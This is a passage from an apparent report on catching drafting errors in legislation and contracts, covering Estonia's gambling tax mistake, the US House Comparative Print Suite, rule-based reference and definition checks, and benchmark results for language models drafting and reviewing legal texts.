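It might have done so anyway. The gambling bill contained all four versions of point 7, so a model could have detected that only one mentioned games of skill. But without section 1 of the Gambling Tax Act, it could not have determined that point 5 also covered games of chance. The different wording might have been a deliberate exception for one year, or the mistake might have been in the later versions. A careful model would have flagged the wording as a possible error, and a reader would have had to check the existing Act to see whether it was one.

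Ilves wants to add the full body of Estonian law, but finding the right text for each bill is difficult. He pointed out that bills do not correspond one-to-one to existing laws. For example, the amending instruction for the 2026 gambling rate names the amending Act of 2023. Software that fetched only that Act would not have retrieved the list of taxable items. It would also have had to fetch the Gambling Tax Act and apply the pending changes in the right order.

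The faulty word was removed and then reinserted while the bill was in progress, so a clean report on an earlier version would have been falsely reassuring. The tool would have to check each new version, including the final text between the second reading and the vote.

### Use by officials

Officials told Ilves that they had already used the tool to find and correct errors in bills they were working on. This is the best evidence that it can catch errors nobody knew about, but the account comes from Ilves, and the article doesn't identify the bills or the errors. Nobody appears to have published counts of the tool's correct warnings, false warnings or missed errors.

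Kokk made the error public before Ilves built the AI checker, but some coverage credits the checker with the original discovery. Stokel-Walker, for example, describes a mistake finder that flagged the faulty gambling provisions.

Official adoption seems to have been limited to encouragement and general-purpose tools. Michal told Stokel-Walker that he had urged parliament to consider AI checks "to avoid possible errors". Parliament also has an internal AI tool, built on OpenAI's models, that can search its database of bills and the official gazette, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Estonian Parliament trains MPs and staff in using AI tools*. This gives it access to existing law, which Apsakaleidja lacked. But unlike a required check on every final text, the tool helps only when staff think to consult it, and the people who handled the gambling bill did not know there was a problem.

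Ilves expects governments to build more sophisticated checkers that apply their own drafting rules, while independent tools like his let journalists and citizens raise alarms. People in Poland, the United States and EU institutions have contacted him. He favors separate national tools with shared specifications, because legal traditions and parliamentary data differ too much for a single system. Italy's Chamber of Deputies is already backing a project that, among other things, checks bills against drafting standards.

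He has also considered having Apsakaleidja email committee chairs automatically when it finds a serious problem, and joked that a chair who ignored such a warning would have "no excuse". That would be fair if most serious warnings were right. With a checker that often rates pedantic points as high risk, a chair could reasonably ignore a warning that later turned out to be correct, and the mistake would again look inexcusable in hindsight.

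## Checking a text by rule: references, definitions and amending instructions

Apsakaleidja depends on a language model's judgment, so some of its warnings are pedantic, and they may differ from one run to the next. A rule-based program tests a text against fixed rules and gives the same result each time. It suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether section 5 has a subsection (d). For amending instructions, the US House uses a rule-based program called the Comparative Print Suite, which carries out a bill's changes on a copy of current law and displays the result. It stops an instruction whose target does not exist, but if the target exists and is the wrong one, it makes the change without a warning.

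### From an English instruction to a changed statute

Since 1929, House committees have had to show how the bills they approve would change existing law. Staff did this by hand, and a large bill could take weeks. An older program that matched fixed patterns of words helped, but small variations in phrasing could make it fail. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023), in *Executing United States Bills into Law*, describe the replacement they built, which the House made available to members and staff from October 2022.

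Amending instructions suit this kind of software because their vocabulary is small. The developers collected 284,094 amending phrases from 28,014 bills and found that 130 words, such as "striking", "inserting" and "paragraph", covered 97% of them. Even without the quoted text and the numbers, the phrases took 4,910 different forms (Mador-Haim, Hershowitz and colleagues, *Comparative Print Project*, conference presentation, 2021). That was too many to program one at a time, so the developers gave each word a grammatical role and a meaning, from which the software works out the meaning of the whole phrase. For example, "before" marks a position in an instruction to insert something before "the plan", but it identifies which "and" to remove in an instruction to strike "and" before "the plan".

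The program processes a bill in five steps:

1. It finds the amending instructions by searching for phrases such as "is amended". House bills are XML files, in which tags mark where each provision begins and ends, so the program can pick out the whole instruction.
2. It translates each instruction into commands. The words before "is amended" identify the law and the provision, and the words after it describe the change.
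3. It fetches the provision from a database of current law, in the version that matches the bill's date.
4. It carries out the commands on that text.
5. It saves the amended text under the bill's name and leaves the original law untouched.

The user then sees each affected law with the deleted and inserted words marked. All the changes to one law appear together, even if they come from different parts of the bill. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020) quotes a committee lawyer who had spent about 45 minutes preparing a comparison by hand and then saw the program do it in 10 seconds.

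If the program cannot carry out an instruction, it makes no change and gives a reason, such as "The provision of the Act could not be found." The Clerk lists four possible causes: a drafting error, a gap or mistake in the database, an instruction that the program does not support, and an amendment that is already part of the law. The program often cannot identify the cause, so the user has to find it.

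The program also reports an error or a warning if an instruction to strike the word "President" lacks the phrase "each place it appears" and the word occurs more than once in the provision. Drafters use that phrase when they want to change every occurrence, so without it the word should occur only once.

When an instruction amends a subsection that doesn't exist, it is safer for the program to report an error than to apply the change to the closest match. That could be the wrong subsection, and the misplaced change would look normal. "There's no hallucinations," Ari Hershowitz said of the software, according to The Next Web. He is right that the program adds nothing of its own, but it also carries out a mistaken instruction exactly as written.

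### An exemption in the wrong subsection

Suppose that section 5 of an invented law, the Street Vending Act of 2010, reads:

> (a) Annual fee.—A vendor shall pay a fee of $200 each year.
>
> (b) Late payment.—A vendor who pays after March 1 shall pay a surcharge of $50.
>
> (c) Records.—A vendor shall keep receipts for 3 years.

A member of Congress wants to raise the fee to $250, make vendors keep receipts for five years, and exempt charities from the annual fee. A language model drafts the amendment:

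> Section 5 of the Street Vending Act of 2010 is amended—
>
> (1) in subsection (a), by striking "$200" and inserting "$250";
>
> (2) in subsection (d), by striking "3 years" and inserting "5 years"; and
>
> (3) in subsection (b), by adding at the end the following: "This subsection does not apply to a charity."

The fee increase is sound. In the developers' command language it would look roughly like this:

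```
select law("Street Vending Act of 2010"):section("5"):subsection("(a)");
strike search("$200");
insert "$250";
```

The program finds subsection (a), finds "$200" there once, and replaces it.

The amendment to the receipts rule fails because section 5 has no subsection (d). The program returns a "provision not found" error, and the drafter checks the Act and changes (d) to (c).

The program accepts the charity exemption because subsection (b) exists and the end of a subsection is a valid place to add a sentence. But subsection (b) is about late payment, so a charity is exempt only from the $50 surcharge and still owes the $250 fee that the member wanted to waive. When the drafter corrects the receipts instruction and runs the program again, it reports no errors.

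The printed comparison still helps, because it shows the new sentence under the heading "Late payment". Someone who knows that charities were supposed to be exempt from the annual fee has a good chance of noticing the mistake. In the bill itself, the reader would see only "subsection (b)".

The program would have caught a similar mistake in the fee increase. If the model had directed that change to subsection (b), the program would have searched there for "$200", found only "$50", and reported a failure. Quoting the old text therefore helps check that an instruction targets the right provision, but an instruction that adds text at the end quotes nothing and gets no such check. A drafting office could extend the check by requiring each instruction to name the heading of the provision it changes. "In subsection (b) (relating to the annual fee)" would fail, because the heading of (b) is "Late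 payment". This would work only if the drafter based the heading on the member's request, because a heading the model copied from subsection (b) would match even if (b) were the wrong provision.

The Suite can also compare two versions of a bill, which might have caught Estonia's gambling tax error. Comparing the November correction with the version for the second reading would have marked the extra word as an insertion, and an official would only have had to ask why it was there.

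### What the published figures measure

Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran the program on the bills of the 117th Congress (2021–22). The last row shows the 3,346 amendments that their published categories leave unexplained.

| Result | Amendments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change completed | 134,254 | 69.1% |
| Cited provision not found | 23,976 | 12.3% |
| Provision found, but the change failed | 21,905 | 11.3% |
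| Instruction not understood | 10,670 | 5.5% |
| Not explained | 3,346 | 1.7% |
| Total | 194,151 | 100% |

The program could translate more than 94% of the instructions into commands, which the developers describe as its accuracy, but it completed 69%. They attribute most of the missing provisions to gaps in the database, which is hard to complete because federal law is split between the enacted titles of the United States Code and many separate Acts. Where the program found the provision but could not make the change, the cause was either faulty data or a drafting error, and the developers do not report how often each occurred.

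The precision of these warnings is therefore unknown. In about 46,000 cases the program understood an instruction but could not find the provision or make the change, and many of those instructions were probably sound. The Clerk's office expects the number to fall as the database improves. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026) reports refinements to the language processing but gives no new figures.

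The figures also do not show how many amendments went to the wrong place. The charity exemption, for example, would count as a completed change. The automatic check cannot catch an amendment whose target exists but is the wrong one, so only a person reading the comparison could find the error.

All House staff can compare two versions of a bill, but the tool that shows changes to current law requires an online course, and by July 2026 just over 400 House staff had access to it. Aides without access cannot use it to check a chatbot-drafted amendment for nonexistent targets before sending the text to the House's overloaded drafting lawyers, who all have the tool.

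### Cross-references

A similar method works within a single document, including a contract. To check cross-references, a program can:

1. List every numbered provision in the document.
2. Find every phrase that looks like a reference, such as "clause 8.2", "sections 4 to 9" or "the preceding paragraph".
3. Complete short references from their position, so that "subsection (b)" inside section 5 becomes section 5(b).
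4. Look up each result in the list and report any that is missing.

Finding and completing the references takes the most work, because drafters write them in many different ways. *An automated framework for detection and resolution of cross references* combines the structure of the legal text with language patterns derived from Luxembourg's French-language legislation.

Checking references to other documents requires an outside source. The drafting tool Lawmaker warns the user if it cannot find a cited document on the UK's official legislation website, according to its help page *Warnings about references*. The document may not exist yet, or its name may be mistyped.

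United States Legislative Markup (USLM), the format for US federal legislation, represents a reference as a path. Subsection (a) of section 1 of title 5 of the US Code is `/us/usc/t5/s1/a`, and adding a date selects the version in force on that day. The date is useful because renumbering can give a section number to a different provision.

Checking that every referenced provision exists would have caught the error in the UK tumble dryer rules, which set starting dates for three nonexistent paragraphs. It would not catch the error in "The tenant may end the lease under clause 8.2" when the tenant's right is in clause 8.3, because clause 8.2 also exists. A program can make that error easier to see by printing the target's heading beside each reference. Even a reader without legal training could then see that "clause 8.2 (Landlord's right to end the lease)" does not belong in a sentence about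 the tenant's right.

Software can also prevent errors caused by renumbering. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *United States Legislative Markup* (2013) gives each provision a permanent identifier that it keeps when moved, while a copy gets a new one. A drafting tool that links references to such identifiers can update the numbers automatically. But if the drafter linked to the wrong clause, the reference will still point to that clause after the update. And a language model that rewrites a contract as plain text may drop the links, so the program would have to find the references in the text again.

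### Defined terms

To check definitions, a program collects every defined term, usually from phrases such as "the term 'X' means", and finds each place the document uses it. It can then report terms that are defined but never used, used but never defined, or defined twice.

Undefined terms are easiest to find in contracts, where drafters capitalize defined terms. If a contract mentions "Approved Carriers" without defining them, the capitals make the omission easy to spot. Statutes often give special meanings to ordinary lower-case words, so a program cannot easily tell whether "vehicle" is missing a definition.

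Double definitions also need interpretation. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel advises that "means" introduces a complete definition, while "includes" leaves room for other things. A second definition that uses "includes" may be a deliberate addition, but two different "means" definitions of the same term for the same part of a document are almost certainly a mistake.

A check of defined terms can directly catch a definition with the wrong scope. If a definition that should cover a whole Act opens with "In this section", a program that records the reach of each definition will report every use in other sections as undefined. The check gives at most an indirect clue when a provision uses the wrong defined term. Suppose a penalty falls on each "Distributor" when the parties meant "Dealer". Both terms have definitions, so the sentence passes. But if "Dealer" should have appeared only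 in the penalty, the check will list it as an unused definition, and someone who asks why may find the error.

### Hierarchy

Legal document formats can come with a schema, a set of rules for how the parts of a document may fit together. A validator reports any file that breaks these rules. The best-known formats for legislation are USLM and Akoma Ntoso, an international standard for parliamentary, legislative and judicial documents.

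These schemas are fairly loose. The Law Revision Counsel's guide allows any level of a document inside any other, because old statutes have irregular structures. The schema itself, the Government Publishing Office's *United States Legislative Model (USLM)* (2024), describes its rules as "more permissive than is absolutely necessary" for the same reason, and it accepts even an empty document as valid.

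A drafting office could apply stricter rules to new text. Cover Pages' *Customizing Akoma Ntoso* shows how to make a number and a heading compulsory for each unit. A rule requiring consecutive numbers would also be useful. An instruction to redesignate clause (iii) as clause (vi) changes the label but doesn't move the text, so it can put a list out of order, which a sequence check would detect.

None of these checks flags the liability cap in clause 9.4. It is numbered, follows clause 9.3 and is inside an article, so it is valid under any general schema. A company could write a rule for its own standard contracts requiring any clause with "total liability" and "shall not exceed" to be in the liability article. That rule would flag clause 9.4, but it would also flag a cap on losses from leaks that the parties deliberately put in the confidentiality article.

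| Kind of misplacement | A rule-based check flags it if | The checks pass it if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong place in the hierarchy | The numbering breaks, or the schema forbids that level there | A refund right for everyone is a valid paragraph of the section on business customers |
| Wrong target of an amendment | The target, or the old text that the instruction quotes, does not exist | The charity exemption goes into an existing subsection |
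| Wrong cross-reference | The target does not exist | Clause 8.2 exists, but the drafter meant 8.3 |
| Wrong defined term | The term has no definition, or the intended term is left without a use | Both terms have definitions and other uses |
| Wrong scope words | The definition is too narrow, and other sections use the term | The definition is too wide |

### Translating provisions into code

People can test whether a provision has the right effect, not just the right form, by translating it into rules that a computer can run. Language models speed up the translation but can misplace content in it.

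*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* used a customized version of ChatGPT-5 to turn Article 6 of the GDPR into if-then rules and then into a program. Article 6 lists the grounds for lawfully processing personal data, such as consent or the need to perform a contract. For each ground, the model wrote a main rule and some explanatory sub-rules, and legal experts compared them with the regulation.

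The experts could not find a consistent principle behind the split. Article 7 of the GDPR sets several conditions for consent. The model put the organization's duty to be able to prove consent into the main rule and the person's right to withdraw it into a sub-rule. It left out the requirement that a request for consent be in clear language. It added a condition to the main rule on contracts that the processing must follow the general principles in Article 5, but it did not add this condition to every ground, even though those principles apply to all processing.

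If someone ran the rules, a company that broke one of the general principles would fail the rule on contracts because of the extra condition, but could pass a rule for another ground that lacked it. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and the condition is good law, but its scope is wrong. The study covered one article and one model configuration, and the model sometimes picked out slightly different related provisions even with the same prompt.

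Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports errors that were harder to notice. In January 2024, he had GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's, translate four English rules into code. All four looked plausible, and he accepted them. While preparing the paper more than two years later, he found that three were wrong.

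One rule required anyone who was blond or not wearing a tie to leave the room, but the code ordered everyone out. Three of its four test people did have to leave, so the code was right about them. It was wrong about Alice, who wore a tie and was not blond, and Wiles overlooked her case. Another rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would treat a satellite 400 kilometers directly above the station as zero kilometers away.

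The third faulty translation concerned a secretary's duty to write a manager's obligations in his diary. The code never checked whether the person with the obligation was a manager, so it gave Laura a duty to record a task for Dave, who was not a manager. GPT-4 had written the correct answer, no obligation, in a comment beside the test, but neither the model nor Wiles compared the comment with the output.

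Wiles expects newer models to translate better, and four sentences from one session are weak evidence of error rates. But the mistakes show that a program can run without reporting an error and still apply the wrong rule.

### Test cases with known answers

A test case is a set of facts together with the result that the text should produce. Take the supply agreement, whose £400,000 cap was meant for defective goods but applies to leaks in clause 9.4. Someone translates the contract into code and runs four cases:

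| Losses in the year | Payment the parties agreed | Payment under the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 million from defective goods | £400,000 | £3 million | Fails |
| £3 million from a leak | £3 million | £400,000 | Fails |
| £3 million from each | £3.4 million | £3.4 million | Passes |
| £300,000 from defective goods | £300,000 | £300,000 | Passes |

Either failure would expose the misplaced cap, but badly chosen tests would miss it. When both losses occur, the two errors cancel out, and a £300,000 loss does not reach the cap. As with Alice, the useful tests are those where the right and wrong texts give different answers.

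The code also has to follow the contract's wording, including its mistakes. A model translating the agreement into code might put the cap with the rules on defective goods, where caps are common. All four cases would then pass even though the contract was still wrong. The legal experts in the PROLEG study used a standard they called structural resemblance, under which each rule should represent one article or part of one, without conditions imported from elsewhere. Someone reviewing the code for Article 12 should therefore find nothing in it that comes from Article 9.

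People who know what the text should achieve must write the expected answers, and they should work from the term sheet or policy instructions, not from the draft. A lawyer or a model that took the answers from clause 9.4 would expect the Supplier to pay £400,000 for a leak, and every test would pass. For a contract, both sides should agree on the answers before signing. In *Chartbrook*, one worked example, such as a flat that sells for £200,000 and earns no extra payment, would probably have revealed the disagreement over the price formula years before it reached a judge. The parties could also attach their examples to the contract, where a court could use them.

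The expected answers for a bill's test cases should come from the sponsor's office or the responsible ministry. Estonia's finance ministry, for example, could have recorded that a company with €1 million of taxable revenue from online slots in 2026 should owe €55,000. Under the Act as passed, it owed nothing. A test using only games of skill would have missed this error, so the ministry would have needed a case for each kind of game, and to rerun the cases on each new version of the bill.

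The tests can be wrong too. Wiles wrote rules for an imaginary robot guard dog that correctly required it to stop intruders at night and stay near the house, but his tests reported failures because they were written to expect the same answer from every rule. A failed test shows only that the text, the code or the expected answer contains a mistake, and a person has to work out which. For a short contract, it may be simpler to skip the code and have someone who did not draft the contract work through the four cases above with a calculator, applying each clause exactly as written.

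## Experiments: models that draft clauses and models that look for planted flaws

Rule-based checks pass clause 9.4 because its form is correct. Catching it takes a reader who understands what the clause does and can compare that with the deal. A language model might be able to do this, and researchers have tested models as both drafters and reviewers. Their results show fairly clearly that small models often draft clauses that need a lawyer's corrections, and that the models of 2025 reviewed contracts badly. It is much harder to tell how many misplaced provisions either process would leave in a finished document.

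### Four small models as drafters

*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (September 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. These are small, cheap models that a company might use for drafting in bulk, and they are much weaker than the best available. The researchers asked for 22 types of clause, including confidentiality, indemnity and limitation of liability. For each type, they wrote prompts aimed at 34 ways a clause can fail, such as being invalid, incomplete or ambiguous, in contracts with businesses, consumers and government bodies. Each model received 2,244 prompts. Qwen 3.5 Flash failed on some of them, which left 8,956 scored clauses according to the study's text and 8,869 according to its results.

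The LENS-CRAFT scoring scheme rates each clause on nine qualities, including legal soundness, completeness, risk allocation and formal drafting. Scores run from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or otherwise dangerous), and a clause's risk level is its worst score. If a clause scores 1 on eight qualities and 4 on risk allocation, its average is 1.3, which looks excellent, but a court might not enforce it.

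| Risk level | Meaning | Clauses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-ready | 2,120 | 23.9% |
| 2 | Generally safe | 1,493 | 16.8% |
| 3 | Ambiguous or risk-prone | 3,222 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Problematic or potentially unenforceable | 2,027 | 22.9% |
| 5 | Highly dangerous or litigious | 7 | Under 0.1% |

About 59% of the clauses were at level 3 or 4. The models differed widely. GPT-5.4 Nano had 42.6% of its clauses at level 1 and 12.8% at level 4 or 5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 9.3% at level 1 and 27.9% at level 4 or 5. Clauses for consumer contracts were the riskiest, often because they shifted too much risk onto the consumer.

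The worst-score rule makes these figures look more alarming than they are. If each of the nine qualities had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3 or worse, 61% of clauses would be rated level 3 or worse, since $1-0.9^9\approx 0.61$. The nine scores are surely correlated to some extent, but a total of 59% is still compatible with clauses that are sound in most respects. Test robustness was among the weakest scores and could decide a clause's level by itself, but it includes whether a model's output stays stable when the prompt changes, which nobody can see from a single clause. The prompts also targeted known weaknesses, so ordinary requests would probably produce better clauses.

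Language models did most of the scoring. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each assessed a clause, then ranked one another's assessments without knowing which model wrote them, and the top-ranked assessment counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also one of the drafters, but it doesn't seem to have favored its own work, since its clauses had the worst results. People reviewed about 10% of the clauses, but the study does not report how often they agreed with the models.

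The study barely tested placement because the models wrote each clause on its own. The drafting models did well on architectural coherence, but the scoring models were not given the neighboring clauses and would have given clause 9.4 the same score in Article 9 as in Article 12.

One of the study's examples resembles the supply agreement. GPT-5.4 Nano capped a provider's liability at the fees paid under the contract and left out the usual exceptions for confidentiality, fraud and infringement of intellectual property. In the supply agreement, that wording would cap liability for leaks as well as for defective goods. The researchers count the missing exceptions as a defect because companies commonly negotiate them. But if the parties had agreed to cap liability for leaks, leaving out the confidentiality exception would be correct. A reviewer could not tell whether the omission was a mistake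 without knowing what the parties had agreed.

### How the CLAUSE benchmark plants flaws

The main test of models as contract reviewers is the CLAUSE benchmark, which Roy Choudhury and colleagues published in 2025 and which consists of real contracts with planted errors. The LENS-CRAFT study also uses the name CLAUSE, but for its own way of sorting prompts.

The contracts came from two public collections. CUAD has about 510 commercial contracts, and ContractNLI has about 600, mostly non-disclosure agreements. The researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite passages in copies of these contracts, adding five or six flaws of one kind to each copy. The model recorded the old wording, the new wording and what the new wording contradicted. Each of the benchmark's five categories, such as omission or structural flaws, has two versions, making ten kinds of flaw. An in-text flaw contradicts another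 part of the same contract, and a legal flaw contradicts a US law. The finished set has 7,514 altered contracts with 23,955 flaws.

Structural flaws come closest to misplaced provisions. The in-text version puts a clause in several places with conflicting implications. The legal version moves a legally required disclosure into an irrelevant or misleading section, which is a misplaced provision in the strict sense.

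A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then decided which flaws to keep. Its instructions were to keep an in-text flaw only if "a reasonable reader would immediately recognize the sections as incompatible". It had to reject any flaw that was subtle, doubtful, or required legal expertise to spot. Three language-processing researchers checked a sample of the flaws and approved 98.58%, and a lawyer confirmed that the categories were realistic.

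This filter makes the answers reliable, but it also makes the flaws easy to find. Roy Choudhury and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of subtle errors, yet they instructed the model to discard such errors during filtering. The filter would have removed Clause 9.4, because that clause contradicts nothing else in the agreement.

### A reviewer that flags almost everything

In the simplest task, a model read one contract, either an original or an altered copy, and answered yes or no to whether it contained any discrepancy. On the in-text structural flaws in CUAD, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 92.0% of the flawed contracts (recall), 48.8% of its flags were right (precision), and 48.1% of all its answers were right (accuracy).

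A recall of 92% sounds impressive until one asks how many of the contracts were flawed, which follows from the three figures. Let $\pi$ be the share of flawed contracts, $r$ the recall, $p$ the precision and $a$ the accuracy. Wrong answers are either missed flaws or false alarms, so

$$1-a=\pi(1-r)+\pi r\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Putting in the figures gives $0.519\approx 1.045\,\pi$, so $\pi$ is about 0.497. Roughly half of the contracts were flawed.

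Out of 1,000 such contracts, 497 would be flawed and 503 clean. Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag 457 of the flawed ones and 479 of the clean ones. A reviewer who flagged every contract without reading it would have a recall of 100% and a precision and accuracy of 49.7%, all higher than the model's. The same calculation can be done for the other models.

| Reviewer | Flawed contracts flagged (recall) | Clean contracts flagged (calculated) | Precision | Accuracy |
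|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.3% | About 81% | 39.3% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.2% | About 73% | 52.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | About 95% | 48.8% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.8% | About 88% | 43.3% | 39.6% |
| Someone who always says yes | 100% | 100% | About 50% | About 50% |

Roy Choudhury and colleagues ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It scored 63.8% on these flaws, below the 66.4% it would have scored by always answering yes.

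Only Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than chance, and not by much. The other three models flagged the clean originals more often than the altered copies, which is strange because a model that missed the planted flaws should have flagged both at about the same rate. The two sets of files may have differed in some other way, such as length or formatting, in which case the scores partly measure that difference.

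The question was also a poor one because long commercial contracts often contain some real inconsistency, so "yes" may be a fair answer for many of the originals. In the ContractNLI set, where about 30% of the contracts were flawed, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 31.0% on structural flaws, again hardly better than flagging every contract.

### Finding the passage and explaining it

Another task asked the models to list every flawed passage and explain each one, since a lawyer needs to know where the problem is. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 42.9% of the same planted CUAD structural flaws, and 75.6% of the passages it reported matched none of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed slightly more (48.8%), but a much smaller share of the passages it reported were unmatched (45.0%). GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B each missed about 68%.

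At these rates, if a batch of contracts had 100 planted flaws and each matching passage identified one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash would report about 234 passages and find 57 of the flaws. Gemini 2.0 Flash would report about 93 and find 51. A lawyer using the newer model would read about 141 more passages to find six more flaws. That could still be worthwhile if a missed flaw cost millions and each warning took a minute to check.

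The scoring was lenient, since a reported passage counted as a match if it shared one sentence with the planted flaw, even if the model gave the wrong reason. On the other hand, some of the unmatched passages may have been real flaws already in the contracts, but nobody checked whether they were.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the explanations, including Gemini's own, from 0 to 5. Gemini's explanations were clear but left out much of why a flaw mattered. Averaged over all the kinds of flaw in CUAD, they got 4.0 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from Gemini for clarity, but only 2.5 and 1.9 for completeness. For legal flaws, the models also had to name the law that the contract broke, and even the best of them named the right one less than 14% of the time. A clear explanation also makes a false alarm slower for a reviewer to dismiss, because the reason sounds sensible.

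These four models are now old, so the benchmark's results are a poor guide to how the best models of December 2026 would perform on the same contracts.

### Newer models on Chinese national standards

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted 7,306 errors of 25 types in 488 of China's national standards. These standards set technical requirements for products and services, and like statutes they have a strict structure, defined terms, cross-references and words such as "shall" and "may" that carry legal weight. Programs inserted the formatting errors, and language models rewrote passages to create errors of meaning. Graduate students then removed faulty examples.

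The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5. An answer counted only if it gave the right section, group and type of error. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest recall, 52.0%, while people trained in the task, two of them experts, reached 83.1% on a separate sample. The models' recall varied greatly between the groups.

| Group | Example of an error | GPT-5.6-sol | Best of the 14 models |
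|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | An appendix lacks the label that says whether it is binding | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Scope | The body covers products that the scope section leaves out | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| Words of obligation | "Should" stands where the requirement is mandatory | 41.5% | 41.7% |
| Terms | A term appears without a definition | 22.9% | 26.0% |
| References | The text relies on a standard missing from the reference list | 34.1% | 60.4% |

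The 75.8% for structure is less relevant to misplacement than it looks, because most errors in that group concern format, such as heading numbers, fonts, lists and page headers. The closest thing to a misplaced provision is in the scope group. The scope section of a standard should only describe what the standard covers, and one type of planted error puts a "shall" requirement there, which may be sound but belongs in another section. The models did well on the scope group, but its recall figure also covers two easier comparisons between the scope section and the body.

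A rule-based program can almost always find some of the errors on which models did worst, such as references missing from the list and defined terms that the text never uses. A model that reads a long document once has to keep track of every reference and definition. Checking whether a term keeps its defined meaning, however, requires judgment.

Wang and colleagues combined the two methods in a system called GB/T-Reviewer. One model call reads the whole standard for every kind of error, other calls each look for one group or type of error, and simple programs scan the numbering, terms and references. A last step merges the findings and removes duplicates. With GPT-5.5 as the model, recall rose from 50.5% to 73.1%. Removing the call that reads the whole document caused the largest loss, reducing recall to about 42%, which is lower than GPT-5.5's recall with a single prompt. One would expect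 this for misplaced provisions, since a call that checks for one kind of error at a time may never compare a passage with the rest of the document.

The strict scoring probably understates how useful the models are, because they often found the right section but mislabeled the error. A person reading that warning might well have found the problem.

The study does not measure precision, and its overall score barely penalizes false alarms. A model that reported 100 nonexistent errors in one standard would lose 7.5% of its score for that standard. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older model that was among the weakest overall, had the best recall on reference errors. It may have reported such errors very often, but this can't be checked without precision figures.

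### Wrong references and conflicting clauses in financial documents

Precision figures are available for financial documents. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors of 15 types in 973 Chinese documents, ranging from stock research reports to insurance contracts and company bylaws. Two of the types matter here:

- An incorrect legal reference points to the wrong law. In one example, a contract says that "basic medical insurance" has the meaning given in China's regulations on government investment, when it should have cited the Social Insurance Law. Both laws exist, so a program that only looked up the reference would pass it.
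- A clause conflict is a contradiction between clauses. In one example, Article 10 forbids ending the contract early under any circumstances and Article 11 allows it.

GPT-4o, the best model in the main comparison, found 27.1% of the wrong legal references, and 60.5% of its warnings about them were right. It found 43.4% of the clause conflicts, and 56.8% of those warnings were right. The experiments with GPT models date from May 2025, so these results are old too. GPT-5 found half of the 198 errors in a small English set, and 57.3% of its warnings were right.

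Two second-year finance students reviewed 100 of the documents. Among errors that need reasoning across a document, which include clause conflicts, GPT-4o found 57.4%, while the students found 44.0%. But only 28.4% of GPT-4o's warnings were right, compared with 84.6% of the students', so someone would have had to check every warning it raised. A team could sensibly use both, with a model listing possible errors and a person checking them, provided that the person also keeps reading the document.

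Longer documents seem to be much harder for models to check. The best F1 score of any model was 58% on stock research reports, which are short, 29% on legal documents, and under 10% on bond prospectuses, the longest type. Length may not explain the whole drop, because different documents contain different errors. But most models also did worst on errors in the middle of a document, so a misplaced clause halfway through a long agreement would be in the hardest position to find.

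### Real laws without an answer key

In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) asked Llama 3.3 to list every ambiguity in the 20 Greek laws that members of parliament had debated most in 2025, without planting any errors. The model listed 312. About 45% were vague terms, 25% details left to later ministerial decisions, 18% circular references and 12% contradictions between clauses. A simple search for set phrases found 214, and the two methods mostly agreed on vague terms and ministerial decisions.

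No legal expert has yet checked the list, so its precision is unknown. Its recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many problems the laws contain. When the researchers ran the model three times on five of the laws, it gave nearly the same mix of categories each time, but it could have made the same mistakes in every run.

After looking through the output, Antonakaki and Ioannidis list the mistakes they expect experts to find:

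- The model sometimes reported standard legal phrases, such as "as more specifically defined", as vague. Lawyers read them as ordinary pointers to another provision.
- It may have taken transitional provisions, which delay the start of a rule, for contradictions, because a rule that does not apply yet looks like an exception to it.
- It probably missed circular references that run through two separate laws, since it could not hold both in its input at once.

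These are expectations, not measurements, but they are plausible, and the last one is directly about misplacement. A provision that points to the wrong part of another law looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't have that law. Models that accept longer inputs can avoid the problem only if someone supplies the right documents.

One reported contradiction is a rule that limits work to eight hours a day, followed by an exception that lets employers and employees agree on up to five more. The exception may well defeat the rule, or it may be the compromise that parliament wanted. The text of the law doesn't show which, so a model that reads only that text can at most raise the question.

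### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers who plant errors know the right answers, so they can calculate recall and compare several models on the same documents. Ilves's informal test in Estonia used a real mistake, but only one.

A bad result on planted errors is also more informative than a good one. The CLAUSE filter kept only contradictions that a reasonable reader would see immediately, but Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 43% of the structural ones when it had to locate them. It would almost certainly have missed a larger share of subtler ones. Even if it had found all the obvious ones, that would not have shown that it could find a clause whose only fault was being in the wrong article.

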